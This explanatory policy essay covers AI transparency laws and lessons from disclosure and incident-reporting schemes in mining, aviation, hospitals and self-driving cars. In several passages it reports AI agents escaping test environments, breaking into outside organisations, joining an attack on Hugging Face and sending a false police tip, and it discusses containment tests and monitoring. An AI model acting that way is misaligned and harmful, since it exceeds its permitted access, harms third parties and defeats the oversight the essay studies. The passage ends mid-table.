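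California's law probably covers at least four of the five American companies and was less likely to influence the three Chinese ones. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), the American companies' average grade fell by 0.3 points for risk assessment and 0.1 for information sharing, while the Chinese companies' average fell by 1.1 and 0.7. The law may have kept American standards from slipping further. But for safety frameworks, the document that California specifically requires, the American average hardly changed and the Chinese average rose by 0.2. These comparisons are not strong evidence because they cover only eight very different companies.

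The grades also combine too many things to show whether system cards improved. Looking at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately gives a better idea of what the law could have changed.

California requires a company to publish its transparency report no later than the model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI already met the transparency index's standard for publishing risk tests at release in 2025, so the law added little for them. Google did not meet the standard, and its information-sharing grade later rose from a C to a B-. The law may have contributed to that rise, but none of the ten information-sharing indicators measures when a company publishes its system cards.

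In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the three companies that published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Their risk assessment grades have since fallen, even though the Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and OpenAI's broad range of tests. The lower grades therefore don't necessarily mean the companies disclosed less. The experts may have expected more because the models had become more dangerous.

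In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk, but Google did not. California now requires companies to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but not how independent those evaluators were. The Institute's 2026 questionnaire covers independence, including whether evaluators have financial ties to the company or depend on it for business. The answers could become more useful than a list of evaluators' names.

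Companies now publish more about their internal models, though mostly in their policies. Google DeepMind added internal use to its framework, and Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover some internal models. In July, the Institute still recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff begin using a model widely, rather than afterwards. California's main requirement on internal use is that companies send summaries to a state office, so the indexes can't measure whether the requirement improved assessments.

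The clearest change is in plans for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute found none at the five American companies in November 2025, and OpenAI published one six months later to meet Californian and European requirements. This is good evidence that legal duties can lead a company to publish a document it hadn't published before, but it doesn't show how much each jurisdiction's requirements contributed.

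The EU's rules complicate the whole comparison because they began to apply in August 2025, and companies were preparing for enforcement to begin in August 2026 while they adjusted to California's law. Wan and colleagues thought it was too early for the EU code to have affected how much companies disclosed in 2025, but they believed it had already influenced what companies wrote. They pointed out that Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the code names, to its safety framework. One of the index's leaders also helped write the code, so he isn't a neutral judge of its influence, but anyone can compare the code with Google's framework.

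The models changed too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company with such a model would have more dangers to report under any rules, and more journalists would ask about them. The experts may also have applied a stricter standard in 2026, because the Institute gave them a summary of the new state laws alongside the evidence. If so, a company that had changed nothing could receive a lower grade.

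### Good reports from companies that missed incidents

The incidents of 2026 show that a high grade can be a poor guide to a company's controls. By 3 June, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic's and Google's models had broken into outside organisations and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but none of this was public. In July the Institute ranked these three companies highest and put OpenAI first for risk assessment.

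The experts could not have known about these events, and the ranking may still be right. Companies with lower grades may have had similar incidents that they didn't notice or disclose. But a developer can publish thorough tests of its model's capabilities and still run those tests in an environment that the model can escape from. The tests and the environment require different expertise, and outsiders see much more of the tests.

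The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't always distinguish a company that takes few precautions from one that describes them badly. Its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributed the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety work. A company could close some of that gap by writing more without making its models any safer.

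Companies can also raise their transparency scores by tailoring their disclosures to the criteria. In the 2025 transparency index, companies gained an average of almost 10 points after seeing their initial scores, mostly by clarifying or adding to what they had disclosed, and AI21 Labs gained 19. This made the information more complete, as the index intended, but companies didn't have to improve any safeguards to earn the points. If a regulator used a similar checklist, companies would have a strong reason to spend money on better writing before better safeguards.

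Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of their safety reports. The transparency index treats a risk test as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts. But publishing the prompts from a test of biological weapons knowledge could help someone looking for dangerous information, and a later model might learn the answers from them in training. Details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Still, Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe these protections in general terms with little or no loss of security, and both Anthropic and Google have done so despite citing security as a reason for withholding other information.

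### What outsiders can do with a published report

Supporters of disclosure can reply that outsiders cannot find mistakes in information that a company never publishes. For example, OpenAI published how often its Astra model refused forbidden requests, so readers can ask what would stop an attacker who kept trying. They would have had much less reason to ask if OpenAI had written only that Astra resisted misuse well. OpenAI also published both versions of its framework, so critics could object when it removed persuasion from its list of severe risks.

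Publishing a claim can also be useful even if nobody can check it at the time. OpenAI reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in tests that gave it a chance to cheat. If Astra does this in real use, outsiders will know that the tests missed something important, and investigators can ask why. California's ban on misleading statements gives companies another reason to be careful, but a vague statement is much harder to prove false than a number.

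If some information is too dangerous to publish, a company could give independent testers the full results and let them publish their conclusions. Readers would then need to know how long the testers had, what they could access, who paid them and whether the company could edit their report. METR disclosed much of this about its investigation at OpenAI, which makes it easier to judge what the investigation could establish.

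System cards would be easier to compare if they all reported the same few facts. Each card could state when the risk tests finished, when staff began using the model widely, which version the testers examined, and how many serious safeguard failures the company found and fixed. These facts would be of little use to an attacker. They would show whether a company tested its model before relying on it, and researchers could use them to compare companies before and after a new law takes effect.

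## What public disclosure did to safety in mines, workplaces, water, restaurants and hospitals

A disclosure law usually covers all the leading AI developers, so researchers have no similar companies to compare them with. Older industries have been easier to study because new rules often applied to some firms but not others. Economists can measure how safety changed at the firms under a rule and subtract the change at other firms over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed safety equally in both groups, such as better equipment. It is accurate only if safety in the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the rule.

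### Mine records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published inspection results on its website since 2000, but few people visited the site.

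Congress responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. Mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to include serious citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector ordered miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the company had four business days to file a separate notice. These duties applied even if the information made no difference to investors. Almost all of the information was already available to the public, so any effect of the rule had to come from more people seeing it.

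*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) measured that effect by comparing mines belonging to 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, using data from 2002 to 2013. The citation analysis covered 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second, and accounted for lasting differences between mines, such as the greater danger of digging coal.

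| Outcome | Measure | Change at mines under the rule, relative to other mines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety citations | Citations per hour of inspection | 11% fewer |
| Serious injuries | Injuries causing death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, per 200,000 hours worked | 13% fewer |
| Labour productivity | Tons of coal per hour worked, at coal mines only | 7.1% lower |

In other versions of the calculation, citations fell by up to 13% and injuries by 12% to 16%, or roughly one fewer serious injury for every million hours worked.

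The added labour cost was about 0.9% of revenue, although the paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity. The paper assumes that labour costs equal 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, and 7.1% of that is about 0.9%. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that the safety gains were worth the cost, because they had no objective way to weigh one against the other.

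The fall in citations is unlikely to mean that inspectors became more lenient once serious citations had to appear in financial reports. If they had been downgrading serious violations, minor citations should have risen, but those fell too, even though companies didn't have to disclose them. The fall in injuries is further evidence against leniency.

Public anger after the explosion is harder to rule out as an explanation, since it might have put more pressure on publicly traded companies. Christensen and colleagues checked the response to fatal accidents in 2006, when Congress passed a safety law that covered every mine, and found that the two groups responded similarly. The groups had also followed similar trends before 2010, and companies under the rule did not become more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to private owners. These checks make the result fairly convincing, although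 public anger could still have worked differently in 2010 than in 2006.

Gilje and Wittry's *Is Public Equity Deadly?* found that safety in coal mines deteriorated sharply under publicly traded owners, mainly where productivity rose most. Publicly traded owners may therefore have had more room to improve than private ones, so the same disclosure rule might do less for private companies.

Investors seem to be part of the explanation. After a company filed notice of an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% over two days, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. The average fall was larger for coal mines, at 0.77%. Before Dodd-Frank, when such orders appeared only on the inspection agency's website, share prices hardly moved. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more after an order if the company had reported it to the SEC.

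The new reports made it easier to see which parent company was responsible, because the owner named on the agency's website was often a subsidiary. Top executives also had to sign off on their companies' safety records every quarter. The study could not establish how much this mattered compared with pressure from investors.

Researchers still dispute how widely the result applies. In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, Glaeser and Guay (2017) discuss when other SEC disclosures could be expected to spread information in the same way. In *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, Olsen et al. (2020) are more sceptical about the mine rule itself. They argue that such rules are unlikely to achieve their goals unless governments have research on how serious an event should be before companies must disclose it.

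The study also does not show whether disclosure prevents disasters. The United States had only five major mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, too few for this kind of comparison. Fewer citations and injuries may make an explosion less likely, but nobody has measured whether this rule reduced that risk.

### Press releases and water reports

Publicity can also change the behavior of firms it doesn't name. In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a fixed amount. The cutoff was $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. Some offices already did something similar. A month earlier, OSHA had announced $73,275 in penalties at a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

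Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA's policy called for a press release only about the first. Employers couldn't aim to stay below the cutoff because OSHA hadn't made it public. Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces in the same industry and area after penalties just above the cutoff and after penalties just below it.

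In Johnson (2017), an earlier version of the paper, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at such workplaces within 5 kilometres. They also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. Fear of appearing in the newspaper apparently reduced violations more than an inspection did, since previous research had found that inspecting a workplace reduced later violations there by 28% to 48%.

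The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2014), estimated that violations fell by 33%. The 2017 version estimated that it would take at least 40 inspections to achieve as much as one press release, and the published paper raised this to 210. Johnson could observe violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspected, fewer than 1% of the total each year. The violation figures could be misleading if press releases changed which workplaces inspectors visited, but the 2014 version found no evidence that they changed the chance of an inspection.

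Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, whether or not their own staff were unionized. Employers there may have expected workers to use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association suggests that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the policy.

Disclosure seems to have made drinking water safer too, even though households usually can't switch suppliers. A 1996 law requires US suppliers to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44% as a result. Their severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure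 rules.

The study compared large utilities with small ones, and the large ones may have found it easier to improve for other reasons. It also covered only one state. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) later looked at the whole country and found no sign that suppliers had neglected other standards to reduce the violations customers were most likely to notice.

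The reports were not especially good, and the Transparency Policy Project found that they had improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, despite expert advice. Suppliers may have fixed problems just to avoid mailing out bad news, in which case the duty to report could have worked even if few customers read the reports closely.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 1998, and they became one of the best-known examples of successful disclosure. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and concluded that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

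Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more data and found that this result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect.

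They also objected that the original study left out one of the most common causes of food poisoning and covered too short a period. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, so one bad year can make a useless policy look successful.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. One possible defence is that the Los Angeles grades also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such a spillover would also undermine the original comparison. According to a summary of their response, adding two earlier years of data makes the apparent benefit disappear.

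Ho and colleagues have the stronger case, because the outbreak explains why illness fell in places without new grades. But their improved methods could have missed even a substantial benefit, so nobody knows whether the Los Angeles grades prevented illness.

Christensen and colleagues cite Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once customers would see the result. A restaurant could therefore get a better grade without a cleaner kitchen. *Fudging the Nudge*, which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found problems in how officials designed and carried out grading.

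Voluntary grades have a different weakness, which is that restaurants can opt out. Under the voluntary system in Maricopa County, Arizona, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, *Incomplete Disclosure*).

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on coronary bypass surgery so that patients could compare results. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects by comparing heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. They used national data from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

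The report cards had some benefits. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that didn't count towards the report cards. Overall, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients and society, at least in the short run.

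A surgeon's death rate can fall without any change in skill. If a surgeon operates on 90 fairly healthy patients, of whom one dies, and ten very ill patients, of whom two die, the death rate is 3%. Turning away the ten very ill patients would lower it to about 1.1%, even if all ten did worse without the operation. Officials can adjust the rate for how ill patients are, but a surgeon may notice signs of weakness that aren't in the records and turn those patients away.

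This evidence covers older patients in two states during the first few years of the policy. Hospitals and officials may have learned to use the figures better later. The evidence is still a serious warning, because the report cards measured something patients cared about and people responded to them.

### Counting AI failures

Disclosure had the clearest benefits where outsiders could count failures, compare similar firms, check the figures, and put pressure on firms that did badly. This is a reasonable interpretation of a few studies, none of which tested all four conditions together. Frontier AI only partly meets some of these conditions.

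Researchers could study mines because citations are common and inspectors record them the same way everywhere. Power-plant emissions are also easy to measure. Yang, Muller and Liang found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* that plants reduced their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7% after the US government began requiring reports from large emitters and publishing the data.

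For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be the number of times they crossed a security boundary per hour worked. California's law doesn't require companies to report either the crossings or the hours. Without the hours, a company that doubled its use of agents could look twice as careless even if its controls were as good as before.

The figures would also be noisy. If a developer had 80 such incidents a year and disclosure reduced them by 13%, as it did injuries in mines, there would be about ten fewer. If incidents happened independently, chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about nine. But AI incidents can come in clusters, as food poisoning does. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and the year's total would depend heavily on whether the company counted that as one incident or hundreds.

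A low count of small failures would not show that a company could handle a large one either. Emergency performance is easier to measure. For example, after OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym, it took ten days to shut down the last known version of its research model. A developer could rehearse such a shutdown every few months and publish how long it took, so that outsiders could track the results without waiting for a disaster.

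### Comparing developers with different models

A developer that runs hard tests on its most dangerous models can look worse in public reports, just as a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients can. OpenAI's ExploitGym was one such test. A company that ran easier tests would probably have had fewer escapes to report, but it would also have known less about its models. If customers and officials ranked developers by the number of escapes, the easiest way for developers to improve their rank would be to stop running difficult tests.

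In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, and in the surgery study, people avoided difficult cases when the results were public. It is therefore better to require companies to publish how much they test and how capable the tested models are, alongside the number of failures. An authority could also give every developer the same containment test, for example by placing an equally capable agent in each company's test environment and measuring whether the agent could get out and how quickly staff noticed.

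Developers also need common definitions. Mine inspectors apply safety standards set by the federal government, but the US federal definition of a control incident depends partly on the limits each operator sets for its own agents.

A government could also make the effect of a new duty easier to measure by introducing the duty at different times for different developers. The estimate would still be rough because there are so few developers, whereas the mine study had more than 20,000 mines outside the rule.

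### Who could put pressure on a developer

Mining companies had investors who could sell their shares, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were still private at the time of their agents' break-ins and had no daily share price. Their private investors may still care about safety, but the mine study provides little evidence of how such investors would respond to disclosure. Christensen and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to private firms.

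Business customers could refuse to buy from a developer with a poor record, but many victims of AI incidents won't be its customers. For example, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who were not a customer. Customers might even prefer a less cautious developer if its models did more for the same price. Market pressure is therefore likely to work best for failures that also harm the buyer, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

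Employees may have more influence. Johnson found that press releases worked where workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers with rare skills can usually find another job. If they learn that their employer has ignored warnings, they can demand changes or leave. Published incident records could also let them compare their employer with competitors. This reading of Johnson's result is optimistic, because factory workers were worried about their own injuries, while an AI accident would mostly harm other people.

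Governments can also make publicity damaging to a company, as Australia's did for OpenAI after the Medicare break-in. But officials and customers need to see the information in time to use it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores in San Francisco, found that showing the scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A warning on restaurants with serious violations reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

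AI developers could similarly put a short, standard incident record on the page where businesses buy access to a model, because few buyers will search a long system card for the same information. California could publish a comparable record for each large developer, but its law keeps individual incident reports confidential. The studies of mines, workplaces and water give little support for this confidentiality, because confidential reports don't put public pressure on a company. The case for confidential reports depends on whether officials and other developers learn from them, which is the aim of similar schemes in aviation.

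### Checking the figures

Federal inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. The inspectors write the citations, so a mine owner can't improve the record by omitting a violation. Owners do report injuries themselves, but Christensen and colleagues counted only serious cases, which are hard to hide, and misreporting can carry a prison sentence of up to five years.

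No authority regularly inspects frontier developers in this way, although the European Commission's new powers and Illinois' audits could bring regular inspection closer. Until inspections become routine, the public record will mostly contain what developers look for, find and choose to disclose. Even a company willing to disclose can miss cases, as Anthropic did in its first search for break-ins.

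Inspectors also need to be independent of how the company reacts to their findings. When restaurant grades became public, inspectors scored more generously near the grade cutoffs, and AI auditors face a similar temptation. If officials assigned the auditors, as one Californian proposal suggests, they could also pay them from a mandatory fee on every developer.

Reading a random sample of agent records would be a useful start, but it would miss rare events. If an inspector read 3,000 randomly chosen runs and found no breach, she could be about 95% confident that breaches occurred in fewer than one run in 1,000. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 runs and found break-ins at three organisations, so a sample of 3,000 could easily have contained none of them. The inspector would do better to search network records for every supposedly isolated test that reached the internet. She could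 also have an agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action without warning staff, then check whether they noticed and whether the company's incident count included it.

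## What incident reporting achieved in aviation, medicine and automated driving

Many industries ask people to report failures to an authority, often in confidence. These reports improve safety only if someone learns from them and can act on the lessons. Aviation has the best-known reporting system, which was created after a warning reached too few people.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

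### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. It asked NASA, the space agency, to handle the reports, because NASA does aviation research but can't punish pilots or airlines. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it deals with a report:

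1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or a hazard, on paper or online.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
3. If the report describes a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to ask for details.
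5. NASA removes identifying information, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroys the original.
6. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search.

The receipt gives people a reason to report. If the FAA learns from radar that a pilot misread an instruction and climbed too high, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence as long as they can prove that a report went to NASA within 10 days. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also requires that the mistake was unintentional, that it didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified, and that the FAA hadn't found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years.

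The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes only if they don't lead to an accident. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

### Hazards found and accidents prevented

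There is good evidence that the system finds hazards. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to specific fixes. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted warning and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting to land. NASA cannot order such fixes, so each one depends on the organisation that receives the alert.

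NASA also says the system contributed to larger changes, including better teamwork training for crews and the "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions during critical parts of a flight. These claims are plausible, but NASA is describing its own programme, and many other people worked on the same changes.

The evidence that the system reduced accidents is much weaker. The system has covered the whole country since 1976, so researchers have no similar group of American pilots without it to compare against. Flying also became safer over the same period for many other reasons, including better aircraft and collision warnings. NASA accepts that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Wei and Heim conclude that the FAA's voluntary systems have helped people learn about safety, a more modest and better-supported claim.

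The number of reports can't show what incident reporting achieved. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says NASA welcomed a 52% rise over 2020 levels in reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a good sign, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020. The final total for 2023 was 106,087 reports, slightly fewer than the 107,879 in 2019, so most of the rise probably reflected the recovery in air traffic.

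### Warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, found that pilots and controllers had been reporting the danger for years (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). From February 2020 to October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports through one airline reporting programme about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, and other systems, including NASA's, held more.

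Automatic records showed the danger more clearly. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters may have been routine, but helicopters on two of their routes came within 500 feet of an airliner between five and six times a month.

The FAA had access to many of these sources and still missed the risk. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but its reviewers mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule, and they didn't classify any of the events as a near-collision. Staff at the airport's control tower used reports to identify dangerous spots, including the place where the aircraft later collided. They proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted the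 changes.

The people who could have changed their behaviour often didn't know there was a problem. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures after it found out. Similarly, before the attack on Hugging Face, separate groups of OpenAI staff each saw only part of what the company's agents were doing.

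An investigator quoted in Washington Examiner's *NTSB* said that managers also "often discouraged filing reports" because the reports reflected badly on their facility, and that employees feared retaliation. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so some of the reports were about its own work. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could damage their reputations, which is one reason to give the job to a neutral body. But a neutral body wouldn't have been enough here, because NASA could only pass its warnings on.

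The board recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. The equivalent for AI agents would be an automatic count of events such as blocked attempts to reach the internet. Staff could then notice a growing problem without first agreeing on whether each attempt was alarming.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Hospitals provide some of the clearest measurements of how much a reporting system can miss. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study based on the medical records of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors read the records to identify patients harmed by their hospital care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each case.

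Staff had reported only about 14% of the events. They hadn't thought they needed to report 62% of them, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had missed this time. The doctors worked from medical records, so they could count harm that nobody had reported, but they would have missed anything the records left out.

State regulators learned much less. In a follow-up study, the inspector general estimated that 12% of the events met a state's reporting requirements, partly because some states had none, and that hospitals had reported just 1% to a state system. Hospitals seem to have failed to file most of the missing reports because they hadn't identified the events internally, not because they chose to hide them. A stricter deadline would have done little to bring in those reports.

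Incidents at frontier developers could go unreported because a narrow legal definition excludes them or because poor monitoring misses them, as with the false police tip that Anthropic took more than two months to find. Better detection would make a developer look worse at first. If a hospital raised its internal reporting rate from 14% to 28%, its incident count would double even though its patients were no less safe.

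Compulsory reporting helps, but it can leave the regulator dependent on the companies it regulates for information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's main database. The regulator might receive very few reports without that requirement, but most of the reports it does receive come from companies with a financial interest in how each failure is described.

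Reporting systems capture some events much more easily than others. A study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's reporting systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A pilot who hits a large bird usually notices, and mechanics may find the damage later. The reports came from more than ten systems. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7% that others had already filed.

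Such incidents can also help in judging safety programmes. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), analysts have studied less serious events, including bird strikes, hoping to detect changes in safety sooner than accident figures would allow. This works best if nearly everyone reports the event. A break-in by an AI agent may go unreported because the victim hasn't noticed it, which would make it more like a hospital injury than a bird strike.

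### The Cruise robotaxi crash

US federal rules require companies to report certain automated driving crashes, but a crash in San Francisco showed that a company could report on time and still omit the most important fact. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. By 2023, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update.

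On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging, both in that report and in its ten-day update. Cruise staff also met with federal, state and city officials on 3 October and tried to show them a video of the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The department obtained a complete copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless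 permits on 24 October.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In a report published in January 2024, the firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. Staff had planned to play the video and let regulators see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings, and staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

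| Authority | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles, October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with Cruise admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

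Cruise admitted to worse conduct in the criminal case than its own review had found. The review still made a lot of useful information public, but a company's lawyers shouldn't make the final judgment on whether the company misled anyone.

The omission mattered for safety as well as honesty. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Anyone who read only the first report would have had little reason to look for this fault, because the report described only a car hitting a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change the software.

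Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company backed by General Motors. Losing its permits was far more serious. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing the cost and growing competition. A regulator's power to stop a risky activity may give AI developers a stronger reason to report honestly than a fine like California's.

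NHTSA has amended the crash order three times. The June 2025 changes extended the deadline for serious crashes from one day to five and reduced reporting of minor ones. The extra time wouldn't have solved the problem at Cruise, where many employees already knew on the first day what had happened. A form with a direct question about what the vehicle did after the impact would have been harder to answer misleadingly.

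### Incidents per mile, per hour and per task

A count of incidents means little without a measure of how many opportunities there were for one to happen. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of such a measure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

Self-driving cars largely avoid the problem because companies can record the miles their cars drive. A company with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate (two per million miles) than one with 10 crashes in 2 million miles (five per million), even though it had more crashes. Miles are still an imperfect measure, since a mile in a crowded city is riskier than one on an empty road. NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes but not total mileage, so researchers have to find the mileage elsewhere. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise did require that company to report its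 miles.

AI models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Consider two invented developers whose agents sometimes cross a security boundary.

| In one year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossings | 40 | 15 |
| Hours worked by agents | 8 million | 1 million |
| Tasks attempted | 1 million | 1 million |
| Crossings per million hours | 5 | 15 |
| Crossings per million tasks | 40 | 15 |

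Developer B has the better record by total count and per task. Developer A has the better record per hour, because its agents spend longer on each task. Each company could publish an accurate figure that makes its record look better than the other's.

Santoro finds the same difficulty in hospitals, where one could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to its advice, or every patient visit during which it was running. Each count gives a different rate for the same harm. None of these rates can show that the AI caused the harm, because that would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

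Developers probably already have the missing figures for agents. They keep logs of their agents' work and charge customers for use, so they could report hours and tasks together with incidents, and separate agents with internet access from those without it. To interpret these figures, outsiders would also need to know how well each developer monitors its agents. Use would be much harder to measure for deepfakes, another of Santoro's examples, because nobody keeps a register of everything that people generate.

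### Choosing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
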